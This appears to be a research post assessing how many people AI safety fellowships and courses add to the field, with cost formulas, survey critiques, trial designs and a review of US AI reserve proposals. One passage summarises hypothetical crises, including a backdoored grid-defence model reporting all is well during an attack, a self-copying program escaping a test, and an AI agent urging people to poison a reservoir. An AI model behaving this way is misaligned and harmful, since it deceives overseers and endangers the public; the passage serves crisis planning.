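Another commenter on Nick's thread, Aïda Lahlou, credited Anaeli V. with the idea of closing a vacancy after, say, the first 70 applications, and called it a good compromise. Horton, Vasserman and Watt (2024) tested a similar limit in *Reducing congestion in labor markets*. They put a soft cap on applications in an online job market, which employers could lift with one click. They found that some openings attract far too many applications and that the cap helped.

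A cap can help because applicants don't consider how much they lower one another's chances. A commenter on Ball's thread gave the example of someone with a 1% chance of a job worth $20,000 to them. Applying is worth $200 to that person, so spending an hour on the first form makes sense if they value the hour at $20. But if 100 people do the same, they can't all gain $200, because there is only one job and somebody would have got it anyway. Their applications together add only as much as the person hired is better than the one who would otherwise have got the job.

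Closing after 70 applications, though, would favor people who apply quickly, including those who automate their applications. A better proposal, from the discussion of *Stop applying and get to work*, is a first form that takes less than 15 minutes and doesn't ask for a CV. A 15-minute form would take 670 applicants about 168 hours in total. If the employer then invited 67 of them to spend two hours each on a full application, the total would be about 300 hours instead of 1,340. If the short form is even moderately good at picking out promising people, the employer would keep some of the benefit of a large pool.

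Programmes may be reluctant to discourage applications because funders like to see application numbers grow. Hazell (2025) mentions in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* that Open Philanthropy staff had a special emoji for celebrating growth in fellowship applications.

Habryka (2025), in *Tell people as early as possible it's not going to work out*, argues that rejecting people early saves them time and, more importantly, prevents bitterness, since a group's fiercest enemies are often former members who had invested a lot in it. He was writing about membership of communities such as LessWrong, not about job applicants. Commenters doubted that anyone can identify the wrong people early with much confidence, but Habryka replied that it is usually quite obvious who they are. One commenter also warned that too much selectivity breeds conformity and resentment.

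Whether a job applicant should give up is obvious only when their score is very high or very low. With a correlation of 0.5 between scores and performance, about one in six of the best tenth of performers would score below average, so an employer who told the bottom half to give up would lose them. Telling only the bottom tenth would lose fewer than one in 100 of the best performers. Dinesh suggests telling all applicants where they ranked, which employers could automate. A commenter replied that a middling rank helps little without a reason. But ranking in the bottom tenth five times is useful information even without one.

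Some fellowships already write more careful rejections. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* compares letters from more than 20 organisations. ML4Good, which runs introductory bootcamps, has seven versions, including one for people who applied to the wrong track and one for those who are overqualified. Near misses go on a waiting list. But almost all the organisations tell people to apply again, and nearly half recommend BlueDot, which is frustrating for someone who has already taken all its courses. Most of this advice is meant to keep people in the field, so it may prolong a hopeless search. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* suggests giving strong rejected applicants a letter of recommendation that other programmes can use. This would save time for the people most likely to succeed, though writing the letters would take time too.

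Courses could put warnings about money on their web pages at little expense, and people would read them before resigning from a job. One commenter on *Stop applying and get to work* advises people to have savings for at least six months longer than they expect to need, and preferably a year. They wouldn't recommend self-funded AI safety work as a first job, and suggest that people who can't afford to quit start in the evenings and at weekends. Another commenter tells anyone with dependants to concentrate on earning money.

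They would also make the problem Alston described worse, because people with savings would carry on and the rest would drop out. To avoid that, somebody has to pay people during the transition. *New talent is coming to AI safety* found that three interviewees had won a transition grant or a paid fellowship. One interviewee who had made it into the field called the grants opaque and hard to navigate from outside.

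## Coefficient Giving's case for more training, and how many people programmes add

Coefficient Giving funds many of the programmes that the critics complain about. Asya Bergal, one of its grantmakers, calls field-building "massively underrated relative to its impact" in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Her team has 11 people, a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its biggest grantees include MATS, BlueDot, Constellation and 80,000 Hours, so she is partly defending her own grants. But in 2021 she divided her time between grants for technical research and grants for field-building, and she later chose to work on field-building full-time because she thought that team had several times the impact. She thinks the opportunities in technical research have improved since then.

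Bergal's essay is mainly an appeal for staff. She thinks that many of the people who would only just get a job at METR, the UK's AI Security Institute or on Anthropic's safety teams could found or help lead a field-building organisation, and would do more good there. Her list of projects worth starting includes retreats for students, workshops for policymakers and journalists, and programmes for mid-career people. It includes no new research fellowship for beginners, although she praises SPAR elsewhere. Someone could accept nearly all of her argument and still think the field has enough research fellowships.

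### The multiplier argument

According to the multiplier argument, if you have 30 years of work ahead of you and spend one of them persuading an equally able friend to work on AI safety, the two of you contribute 59 years instead of 30. Bergal says the argument depends on how good your own work would have been and how easily you can persuade people as talented as yourself. She has no rigorous way to compare field-building with direct work, and relies on her own and her colleagues' judgement. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research, told her that MATS's approach looked at least competitive with Redwood's. He didn't know how many of the new hires were capable of founding anything.

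The argument also holds only if your friend would not have entered the field anyway and the field has room for them. If your friend had an even chance of entering without you, the expected total falls from 59 years to 44. If your friend takes a job that someone just as good would have filled, and that person leaves the field, the total is 29, and you would have contributed more by continuing your own work.

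For a training programme, the argument comes to this:

*net value = N × a × v − C*

N is the number of people trained, a is the share who are added entrants, v is the value of each added entrant's work minus the value of what they would have done instead, and C is the cost. A commenter on Bergal's essay asked why somebody with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should move to AI safety. The world loses more when that person changes career than when Maya leaves her bank.

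For some people v may be negative. Another commenter argued that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic loosely resulted from early field-building, which would make the whole effort harmful so far. Habryka replied that anyone who counts those companies as a harm must also count the benefits, such as a long public record of taking the problem seriously. Bergal agrees, and expects future programmes to speed up AI much less because the industry now has so many other people and so much money. But Habryka thinks some field-building is predictably very bad, especially when it sends people to places whose incentives favour building more powerful AI.

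A commenter writing on MATS's behalf in the same discussion says that its alumni work in safety and capabilities roles in a ratio of 8 to 1. If 80% of alumni work in safety, about 10% work on capabilities. That is well above the 2% whom Kidd counted at the leading companies, though both figures could be right if most alumni in capabilities roles work elsewhere. The commenter isn't worried, and thinks that one new safety researcher probably offsets about 100 median capabilities researchers. That estimate is a guess, but if it is right, the 10% hardly reduce MATS's overall benefit.

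### When the number of jobs is fixed

Displacement adds a term to the formula:

*net value = N × a × (v − d × w) − C*

Here d is the share of added entrants who take a job that another suitable person would have filled, and w is the value of the work the field loses when that other person leaves. If the number of jobs is fixed and employers can fill all of them, d is 100%.

For example, a fellowship trains 100 people at $30,000 each, and 20 of them are added entrants whose work is worth $400,000 each. The work of the people they displace would have been worth 90% as much, so w is $360,000.

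| Jobs that someone else would have filled | Gain per added entrant | Gain from all 20 | Net value after costs of $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | $8.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Half | $220,000 | $4.4 million | $1.4 million |
| All | $40,000 | $0.8 million | −$2.2 million |

The fellowship trains the same people equally well in every row. It stops being worth its cost when other people would have filled about 70% of the jobs anyway.

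The last row may be too pessimistic, because Tom, the runner-up for Maya's job, might not leave the field. He might take another AI safety job from someone else, who then takes a third person's job, and so on until the weakest person who would have had a job goes without. A reader commenting on *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, by Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research, made a similar point about grants, arguing that a strong new project displaces the weakest project that would have been funded rather than the next-best one. If the person who finally drops out is half as good as the added entrant, the last row changes from a loss of $2.2 million to a gain of $1 million. But this requires people like Tom to be able to afford to keep applying, and many can't.

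The number of jobs may also grow. A commenter on Bergal's essay expects much more money for AI safety soon, from donors connected with Anthropic and as a result of wider public alarm. The commenter thinks people worth funding would then be scarcer than money and, because training takes time, wants to start training them now, while conceding that short timelines count against this. More money would reduce displacement if employers could use it to create jobs, but Barnes attributed the crowded job board to a shortage of managers.

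Holton and Yagudin reach a similar conclusion from the funder's point of view. If a government or a company pays a new researcher's salary, the charity that funded the training pays nothing for the later research. If the charity has to pay the salary too, the new researcher competes with its existing grantees for funding. In that case, training more people helps only if the charity has more money than good projects to fund.

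### What Coefficient Giving's survey measured

Bergal spends most of her essay on whether programmes change careers, and addresses how good the alternative work would be only late in it. Her main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents listed the four biggest influences on their careers without being given a list of options, and 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding.

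She warns that her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations, and that people may have thought of the team's grantees because they knew who was asking. Both problems would inflate the 60% figure. The survey also left out people who went through the same programmes and then did something else, so it can't be used to estimate what share of participants a programme affects. Respondents also gave answers such as "my partner" and "inherent curiosity", and an influence that someone names may not have been necessary for them to enter the field.

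Very little of the 60% comes from entry-level training. University groups got 82 mentions, 80,000 Hours got 66, and effective altruism conferences got 38. MATS got six, an early version of BlueDot's online course got five, and two bootcamps run by Redwood got seven between them. Those programmes account for at most 18 people, about 5% of the sample, while Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing alone got 37 mentions. The survey isn't a fair test of the training programmes, because it mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022 and MATS only started in the winter of 2021–22, but the 60% is still a poor argument for more fellowships.

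Bergal also gives career histories, which she admits she partly cherry-picked. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, which he founded to test AI models for deception, would not exist without MATS. Adam Kaufman, a researcher at Redwood, credits a student group at Harvard, a conversation with Shlegeris at a retreat, and an internship he got through MATS. If he needed all three, each organiser can truthfully claim to have added him to the field. But a funder that paid for all three would have added only one researcher, so it can't count researchers by adding up its grantees' claims.

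### How many of BlueDot's students the course added

A programme can better estimate how many people it adds to the field by starting with everyone it admitted. BlueDot Impact did this for its 2022 course. *2022 AI Alignment Course* reports that 450 people applied and 342 received offers. Staff read the applications and judged that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. Two years later they searched for the alumni online, sent them a survey, and counted 123 who worked on AI safety more or less full-time.

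BlueDot gives this share as 37%, including in the title of the version it posted on LessWrong, *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), but 123 of 342 is 36%. The 342 are the people who were offered a place, and BlueDot says that in 2022 it had no idea who was doing the reading or coming to the sessions. Some of the 123 may therefore have learned very little from the course.

Excluding the 18 who already worked in the field leaves 105 people. Of these, 85 had said on their application forms that they wanted a career in AI safety and had some idea of how to get one. The other 20 had planned something else or had no plan. BlueDot compared those plans with what people did later, read their survey answers, and concluded that "most of the 20" would not be in the field without the course. At the end of the post, BlueDot counts all 20 as added, but its own finding of "most" implies that the course added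 slightly fewer than 20 people, or less than 6% of those admitted.

The course cost about £440 per student, or £150,000 in total. The table shows the formula's result for 123 people and for 20, assuming each person's work is worth £50,000 to the field.

| | If the course added 123 people | If it added 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person added | £1,220 | £7,520 |
| Net value with no displacement | £6.0 million | £850,000 |
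| Net value if someone 90% as good would have filled every job | £465,000 | −£50,000 |

A career value of £50,000 is low. At £500,000, the bottom right-hand figure becomes a gain of £850,000. A course this cheap is worth funding if each person it adds does only £7,520 more good over a whole career than the person they displace. The calculation leaves out the students' time and any later training they needed.

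The same uncertainty matters more for an expensive fellowship. The stipend and computing budget that MATS offered for summer 2026 came to $27,000 per fellow. If MATS adds one person to the field for every five fellows, those two items alone cost $135,000 per person added. At BlueDot's rate of 6%, they would cost $450,000. But fellows also produce research during the programme, unlike people taking a reading course, so the people MATS adds don't have to justify its whole cost.

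### Why so few alumni count as added

Programmes select people who are interested in AI safety and good at the relevant skills. Such people are also the most likely to enter the field on their own, so a programme could have impressive alumni even if it taught them nothing. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. People that keen would probably have kept trying to enter the field without the programme.

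The figure of 20 could be too low or too high. Plenty of people plan to change career and never do it, so some of the 85 may have needed the course too. But ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made many people think about AI for the first time, and some of the 20 might have entered the field because of that. BlueDot could have got a rough idea of how many people entered the field without the course by also looking up the 108 applicants it turned down, though they were presumably weaker on average.

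Holton and Yagudin got a similar result for AI Safety Camp, in which teams of newcomers work on a project with a mentor for a few weeks. They traced 101 participants from three online camps and found 21 who had published research on AI or AI safety afterwards but not before. Excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field left eight who had plausibly changed direction. In a separate survey, four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. If none of the people who didn't respond joined the field because of the camp, that would be four of 249 people, or 1.6%.

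They settled on 5% to 10%, and a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher added. The camp's organisers commissioned the study, and both of Arb's directors had attended the camp, so some caution is sensible. Still, Holton had expected almost everyone to be on the way into AI safety already, and was surprised by how many were not.

BlueDot's 6% is within this range. The two studies may agree partly because both relied on somebody reading a person's history and guessing what they would have done otherwise. Both also describe programmes for beginners, in years when fewer people had heard of AI safety. The 20 alumni are 16% of the 123 in the field, so 80,000 Hours' assumption that BlueDot's courses were responsible for one in ten of its alumni's careers was, if anything, too low.

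MATS has better-known results but no estimate of this kind. In 2025, it said that 80% of alumni who had finished before that year worked in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups that were still active. Its advertisement for summer 2026 gives about the same percentage for alumni in general, with no cut-off date.

The 2024 survey covered the first four cohorts and got 72 responses, a response rate of 46%. Of those who answered, 49% had a job or internship in alignment and 29% did alignment research independently. So more than a third of the 78% who "worked in alignment" had no employer, and may have been living on short grants or savings. Because most alumni didn't answer, the true share working in alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others did, to 90%, if all of them did. MATS said at the time that it was looking up every alumnus from public information,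 so the later figure of 80% may not have this problem.

A survey of alumni in the third quarter of 2025 got 123 responses. The unsigned MATS analysis (2026) treats the results as an upper bound, because successful alumni are more likely to reply. In its breakdown by cohort, 83% to 100% of respondents work at AI safety organisations and 50% to 100% at the leading AI companies. These categories must overlap heavily, so the breakdown doesn't show how many alumni work at non-profits.

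The same survey asked how MATS had helped. Better skills came top with 32 mentions, but 30 people mentioned a stronger CV and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills raise the value of someone's work. A CV or a reference mainly helps an applicant get chosen ahead of somebody else, which is displacement unless the employer would otherwise have picked badly or left the post empty. (It can also save the employer time, because MATS has already done some of the screening.)

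If jobs are scarce, the 10% of MATS alumni who started organisations may matter more than the 80% who have work. Suppose that 100 alumni include ten co-founders, two for each organisation, and that the five organisations grow to nine staff each, McAleese's average for technical organisations. They would then provide 45 jobs, more than half as many as the 80 that alumni fill. But some of those organisations would have started without MATS, and if they depend on the same few funders as everyone else, their grants may leave less money for older employers.

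### The value of arriving sooner

BlueDot says its course helped the other 85, who would have entered the field anyway, find useful work sooner and do it better. If the course saved each of them six months, the field gained 42.5 years of work. If the 20 people it added each stay for ten years, they contribute 200 years, so the time saved is less than a fifth of the total benefit. But if very powerful AI leaves only three years for useful work, the 20 contribute 60 years and the time saved is over 40% of the total. People who expect AI to advance quickly should therefore give more weight to the time a programme saves, relative to the number of people it adds.

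Kidd says that MATS deliberately emphasises acceleration over conversion. Producing a researcher takes a long time, many people drop out along the way, and it tends to require an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors. He thinks MATS should be compared with a situation in which junior researchers apply for a grant, move to a city like Berkeley and hope that a mentor answers their emails, "while orgs still struggle to scale even with extra cash". Scholars who had already done AI safety research generally told MATS that the programme was much better than their other options or was critical for finding collaborators.

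It's hard to say how much time programmes save. In MATS's 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. These are alumni's own guesses about papers and blog posts, and publishing earlier doesn't necessarily mean starting a career earlier. Kairos now estimates that its most promising participants begin to have an impact within five to nine months, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. But it attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, which leads people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. If these people would move quickly even without a programme, it saves them less time.

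A fixed number of jobs also limits this benefit, because someone who gets a post six months sooner may just be keeping another person out of it for that time.

### Admitting fellows by lottery

Some American charter schools have more applicants than places and draw names to decide who gets in. *Privately funded, Randomized Control Trials for policy* (2019) reports a study of middle schools run by the KIPP network, in which 47% of lottery winners later enrolled at a four-year college, compared with 41% of losers. Ambitious families are more likely to apply, but both groups had applied, so ambition can't explain the difference. Chance might explain it, because a gap at least that large would appear about one time in 12 if the schools had no effect. That is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

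The random cohort that a commenter proposed for MATS would work in the same way, but MATS could choose only some of its fellows by lottery. For summer 2026, it had about 63 people on a waiting list in addition to the 126 with offers. Mentors could have picked 66 fellows as usual, and MATS could have drawn the other 60 at random from the 123 applicants close to the cutoff. After 18 months, someone would check how many lottery winners and losers worked in AI safety, how soon they had started, and what they had produced.

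One round would be too small to detect most plausible effects. If 80% of winners ended up in AI safety, a trial of this size would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect only if 57% or fewer of the losers did, a gap of 23 percentage points. Having the same chance of detecting a ten-point gap would take about 290 people in each group, or five rounds, which MATS could run in under two years at three cohorts a year. A five-point gap would take about 1,100 people in each group and six years. The estimates for BlueDot and AI Safety Camp suggest effects of five to ten points, though MATS is longer and more intensive and might have a larger effect.

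Rory Fenton, who works at the Centre for Effective Altruism, warned that people might conclude from an underpowered study that a programme doesn't work. Fenton's example was a study of 100 people that could only detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations or more, when the real effect was 0.05. A study of that size would be even less sensitive than that, since with two equal groups it would reliably detect only effects of about 0.56 or more. Several fellowships could pool their lotteries to get a larger sample, but they would learn less about each fellowship.

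Even a large trial would not measure displacement, and could make it look like success. Suppose that 60 winners and 60 losers compete for 80 jobs. Without the fellowship, each group would get 40. With it, the winners get 50 and the losers get 30. The trial would seem to show that MATS raised the chance of a job from 50% to 83%, although 80 people have jobs either way. Measuring displacement would require asking employers whom they would otherwise have hired.

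Besides his argument about urgency, Kidd objected that mentors, whom he calls MATS's main clients, are unpaid volunteers who only want to work with the best people and make the final choice themselves. He also pointed out that the most important results, such as new organisations, take six to 18 months to appear. In favour of a trial, he thought it might show how fellowships compare with other ways of spending money on AI safety and help MATS's staff find something more useful to do.

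The delay isn't a strong objection for MATS, which has run since 2021. A lottery in summer 2023 would have produced results by early 2025. The objection about mentors is stronger, but a lottery near the cut-off could exempt the most sought-after mentors. It would also barely lower the quality of those admitted, because applications predict mentors' ratings so poorly that the last person admitted is probably very similar to the first person rejected.

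A lottery of this kind wouldn't measure the effect on the strongest fellows, who may do most of the valuable research but are also the most likely to succeed without MATS. For a decision about intake, the people near the cut-off are the right ones to study, because their places depend on how many fellows MATS admits.

Another commenter suggested giving applicants who lost the lottery a certificate saying they had been good enough to get in. The aim was to make the lottery feel fairer, but the certificate would also improve the experiment. Both groups would have something impressive to put on a CV, so more of any remaining difference in their outcomes would come from the training.

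Thomas-Walters proposes a cheaper method with no lottery. Programmes already have scores for past applicants and could look up what happened to the people just above and just below the cut-off. Nobody would lose a place, and most of the outcomes are on LinkedIn. At MATS, each mentor's team ranks its own applicants, so there is no single cut-off, but comparing the last people to get offers with those on the waiting list would still be much better than surveying alumni. Kidd agrees that a capable independent evaluator would be better suited to do the evaluation than MATS or its funders. He would like AI safety to have an equivalent of GiveWell, which assesses charities for donors, and says he would fund one himself if he didn't have an obvious conflict of interest.

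## A US proposal for a reserve of AI specialists, and training ahead of demand

Training that looks wasteful while jobs are scarce could prove worthwhile if employers suddenly want many more people. The US government now plans a reserve of outside AI specialists. Both this plan and a more detailed earlier proposal concern people who already have skills and jobs, so the plan supports training people early less than it seems to.

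In November 2025, O'Brien, Williams and colleagues argued in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that the US government has too few AI security specialists to handle a national-security crisis involving AI, and can't bring in outsiders fast enough. The authors work at two think tanks, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Institute for Law & AI, and at Cambridge ERA, which runs the ERA fellowship.

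The proposal describes seven crises that could plausibly happen within two to five years. Two concern defence. In one, a company's model works out classified facts about spy satellites from public sources. In the other, a military warning system raises false alarms and skips the checks that human analysts should make. Two more are cyber crises. A foreign state triggers a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret signal switches on) in an AI system that helps run critical infrastructure, and a spying program built by US intelligence agencies escapes from a test and copies itself across the internet. The other three are biological or chemical. Hackers publish a stolen model that is good at biological design, an attacker tricks a model into helping create a new pathogen, and an AI agent at a drug company designs a poison and tries to persuade people to drop it into a reservoir.

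In the backdoor example, operators of the electricity grid notice small, unexplained changes in power flows, while the AI system that guards the grid reports that all is well. The system also no longer flags a kind of probe it used to catch. Leaving it on may help the attackers, but turning it off would leave the operators without their automated defences during an attack. Specialists would search the model for the backdoor and its trigger, find out whether other systems have the same flaw, and design a way for people to override the model.

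The authors collected suggestions for crises from practitioners and kept those in which AI specialists could help a great deal and the federal government would clearly be responsible. The list therefore can't show how often a crisis would need AI specialists, and the authors give no probabilities.

The full text, which the Institute for Law & AI also publishes, sorts specialists into eight groups and lists the groups that each crisis would require.

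| Group | What its members do | Crises that require it, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Test models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses | 7 |
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Work out why a model misbehaves and how to control it | 6 |
| Multi-agent interactions and safety | Study what happens when several AI systems affect one another | 4 |
| Engineering and hardware | Monitor computing use, and roll back or shut down systems | 4 |
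| Adversarial defence | Remove backdoors and protect models from theft | 4 |
| Data integrity and forensics | Trace contaminated or sensitive data | 4 |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Check security controls against official standards | 1 |
| Application-layer security | Defend AI products against jailbreaks and malicious instructions | 0 |

The counts are rough. No crisis requires the application-layer group, although one begins with a jailbreak, which that group exists to prevent. Still, the top two groups do the kind of work that many research fellowships teach.

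### What the government has done so far

Most of the delay comes from hiring rules and security checks. Even the quicker ways of hiring an outsider routinely take three to six months. A top-secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to over a year, and only US citizens can get one, which rules out much of the country's AI talent. Many people at AI companies also hold shares or options in their employer, and few would want to sell them for a few weeks of government work.

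O'Brien and colleagues make six recommendations, including that agencies list the AI security skills they already have, write crisis clauses into contracts with outside organisations, speed up clearances, and pay for recruiters who can judge technical candidates. They also recommend a new hiring route for specialists from private companies, because one existing route excludes those companies and another bars outsiders from doing the work of regular staff.

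Their most ambitious recommendation, and the only one they think might be enough by itself, is a National AI Reserve Corps. The government would vet and clear specialists from companies, universities and non-profits in advance, bring them together for regular exercises, and call them up for short periods in a crisis. Members would get pay and job protection similar to what military reservists get.

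President Trump ordered something similar in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, 120 days to begin setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people from outside government. The 120 days ended by late October, but the agency only had to start by then, and the memorandum provides no money of its own. It doesn't mention O'Brien and colleagues' work, so it is unclear whether they influenced it.

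The government's reserve may also do different work from the corps that O'Brien and colleagues proposed. The memorandum is mainly about getting the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and the reserve appears in a section on that subject. Its members could spend more time helping agencies to install AI systems than investigating ones that have gone wrong. (Elsewhere in the memorandum, Trump also ordered standard methods for testing AI and told agencies to form security partnerships with companies, which could include joint exercises.)

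### How far this supports training beginners

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the reserve as one of "top non-governmental experts", which excludes someone who has just finished a first fellowship. O'Brien and colleagues' reasons for relying on outsiders also favour experienced people. They think that keeping hundreds of specialists on the government's payroll would cost too much, and that those with the most current knowledge are usually working at the frontier of the technology. Training more beginners wouldn't speed up security clearances, and none of O'Brien and colleagues' recommendations is to train them, although one of the three organisations behind the recommendations does so.

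The interviews conducted for the proposal do support some training ahead of a crisis. Officials and outside experts said that very few people know both AI and biology well, or both AI and cybersecurity, and that such people are often essential because they can translate between specialists. Two groups of experts take far longer to develop a common language than a crisis lasts. But a biosecurity scientist with ten years' experience who learns to test AI models would fill this gap much sooner than a graduate who has to learn both subjects.

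Beginners could also help indirectly, by covering for colleagues whom the government calls up. O'Brien and colleagues expect employers to resist lending their experts in a crisis, when employers need them most. If a safety organisation with nine staff lost two of them for three months, a few trained juniors could keep its routine work going. But the juniors would need supervision, and the two absent staff might be the people who normally provide it.

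The government does hire beginners in other ways. Its two-year Tech Force had brought in about 500 engineers by November, according to Robles (2026), in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*. Tucker (2026), in *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*, reports that the Pentagon is recruiting young people for a two-year "War Force". Newhouse (2026), in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing*, describes a government-wide goal for at least 33% of outside hires to be early in their careers. These schemes offer ordinary jobs now, so they support training people for current vacancies rather than for a reserve.

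### The argument for training before demand rises

There is also a case for training people early that doesn't depend on the government's plan. If the number of AI safety staff that governments, companies or funders want could jump suddenly (a demand surge), and people couldn't train fast enough to meet it, programmes should train them beforehand. Many of those people would do other work in the meantime, forming a looser reserve than the government's, without clearances or contracts. Tom, the runner-up who went back to web development when Maya got the job, belongs to this reserve if, two years from now, he would come back when asked and still know how to test a model.

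The field's history gives the argument some support. Acelas (2025), in *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?*, divides it into three periods. Before 2016, writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that AI safety mattered and suggested what to work on. From about 2016 to 2021, their most engaged readers started doing the work. Much of that work may have had little direct effect, because it came before modern language models, but people learned skills, met each other, and gained experience running organisations and courses. When AI drew wide attention from 2022 onwards, they were ready to recruit and teach newcomers.

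Acelas calls this a simplified story. It is also a single case, and fields that prepared for a surge that never came rarely get written about. Unlike Tom, many of the people who were ready in 2022 had spent years doing the work or running programmes, so they could lead and supervise others. Their example is a good reason to keep a core of experienced people employed through a quiet period, but a weaker reason to give thousands of people ten weeks of training and then send them back to other jobs.

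Sputnik is a weaker precedent for training ahead of demand. The Washington Examiner's *Will Trump's AI talent reserve succeed where the last one stalled?*, an opinion piece from July 2026, describes how the United States rushed to find and educate technical talent after the Soviet Union launched the satellite in 1957. The country started much of this work after the launch and still reached the moon first. But the race lasted until 1969, so a student who entered university in 1958 had time to finish a doctorate and take part.

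The value of training ahead of demand therefore depends on how long the training takes. Bergal, discussing her essay *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, says she has often seen people do useful work less than a year after getting involved. She offers this as a reason to fund training even if little time remains. It also weakens the case for a reserve, because if newcomers can become useful in nine months, training can wait until jobs appear, unless those jobs need to be filled sooner than that. The case is stronger for skills that take years to acquire, such as managing a research team or combining AI with biosecurity, but entry-level training teaches few of these.

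Several developments could cause another surge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law requiring the leading AI developers to assess their models' risks and submit to outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. An executive order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 1 August to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, 2026). The National Security Agency has a key role in the government's voluntary model-testing programme (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). A White House task force has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026),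 so its findings are due around the beginning of February 2027.

The claim that any of this would create many jobs is an inference. Companies and agencies could reassign existing staff to mandatory testing, or use AI to do much of it. The number of new jobs might also be small. A law that put 20 outside evaluators into each of ten companies would create 200 posts, at most a tenth of the number of research fellows who finish in 2026.

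### What a reserve would have to be worth

For one additional person in the reserve, the argument comes to this:

*net value = p × s × m × b − (c + k × t)*

Here p is the chance of a surge, s is the chance that the person is still available and up to date when it comes, and m is how many months sooner they can start work because they trained ahead. The variable b is how much more a month of that work is worth than what they would otherwise be doing, c is the cost of training, k is the yearly cost of upkeep, and t is the number of years they spend in the reserve.

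Suppose a fellowship costs $30,000 per person and upkeep costs $2,000 a year for five years, for a total of $40,000. Assume also that there is a 40% chance of a surge in that time, half of the reserve is still usable, training ahead saves six months, and each month saved is worth $20,000. The expected benefit is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 6 × $20,000, or $24,000, so the field has an expected loss of $16,000 per person. The table changes one assumption at a time.

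| Change to the example | Expected benefit | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| None | $24,000 | −$16,000 |
| The chance of a surge is 80% | $48,000 | $8,000 |
| 90% of the reserve is usable | $43,200 | $3,200 |
| Training ahead saves 12 months | $48,000 | $8,000 |
| A month of work is worth $60,000 | $72,000 | $32,000 |
| Training ahead saves no time | $0 | −$40,000 |

All the inputs are invented, but some can change the answer more than others. The chance of a surge and the usable share can't exceed 100%, so raising either one could multiply the benefit by at most 2.5. If enough trained people are already waiting, training ahead of demand saves no months and the benefit is zero.

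The field already has an accidental reserve of people who finished a fellowship and found no post, and quite a few of them are probably usable. If 1,500 were usable and a surge created 1,000 junior posts, training one more person would give employers slightly more choice but wouldn't bring any work forward. If the surge created 3,000 posts, many would stay empty until new people had trained, and one more trained person could save the full six months. The case for a larger intake therefore depends on a surge that is large as well as sudden. It also depends on employers being able to manage all these juniors when they arrive, because a trained person waiting for a supervisor saves no time.

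The table leaves out one advantage of a reserve, which is that fellowships run mainly for the people who get jobs now have already paid to train those who don't. If Tom's expected value as a reservist is $24,000, his fellowship was not a complete waste, though that figure alone wouldn't justify its cost. This gives some support to Kidd's view that alumni in ordinary technology jobs can count as successes, provided somebody can find them again.

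### Keeping a reserve usable

In the example, half of the reserve is usable when the surge comes. This is roughly the average if, each year, a fifth of the people still in the reserve became unavailable or their skills went out of date, and the surge was equally likely to come at the end of any of the five years. If upkeep could halve this loss to a tenth a year, the average usable share would rise from 54% to 74%, and the expected benefit would grow by about $9,600. It would therefore be worth spending up to another $1,900 a year per person on upkeep.

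That is enough for a short refresher course and a weekend exercise, but not for a salary or a serious retainer. The cheapest way to keep people's skills current is a job that uses them. An engineer who tests AI products for security flaws at a bank stays fairly current at the bank's expense, while Tom forgets more about model testing every month he spends building websites. A programme building a reserve would therefore choose people with suitable jobs to return to, which usually means people in mid-career.

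A reserve would also need a list of its members, their skills and whether they would come. O'Brien and colleagues found that even the federal government has no complete list of its own AI security staff who hold clearances. Training programmes at least have their alumni's names and could ask them once a year about their skills and availability. But programmes can't easily arrange leave from an alum's employer, and someone with a mortgage can't realistically resign to help for three months. This is why job protection matters so much in the proposed corps.

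Enthusiasm for this kind of scheme can also fade quickly. The Department of Homeland Security recruited about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, and by the time O'Brien and colleagues wrote, a number of them had resigned or accepted an offer to leave. Those recruits were permanent, salaried staff, and keeping unpaid reservists interested through several quiet years would probably be harder.

### Short timelines and the time left for training

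Some people have short timelines, meaning they expect AI that can do most expert work within a few years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in 2026 that its forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Safety staff would not immediately become useless then, but the forecast suggests there may be little time to train them.

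One conclusion is that programmes should train people now because there will be no time later. Suppose useful human work ends in mid-2028, 18 months from now. A newcomer who needs six months to become useful and starts today can then contribute for a year. If the same person waits for a surge at the start of 2028 before training, they finish just as their help stops mattering. Even if training takes a year, someone who starts now can still contribute for six months.

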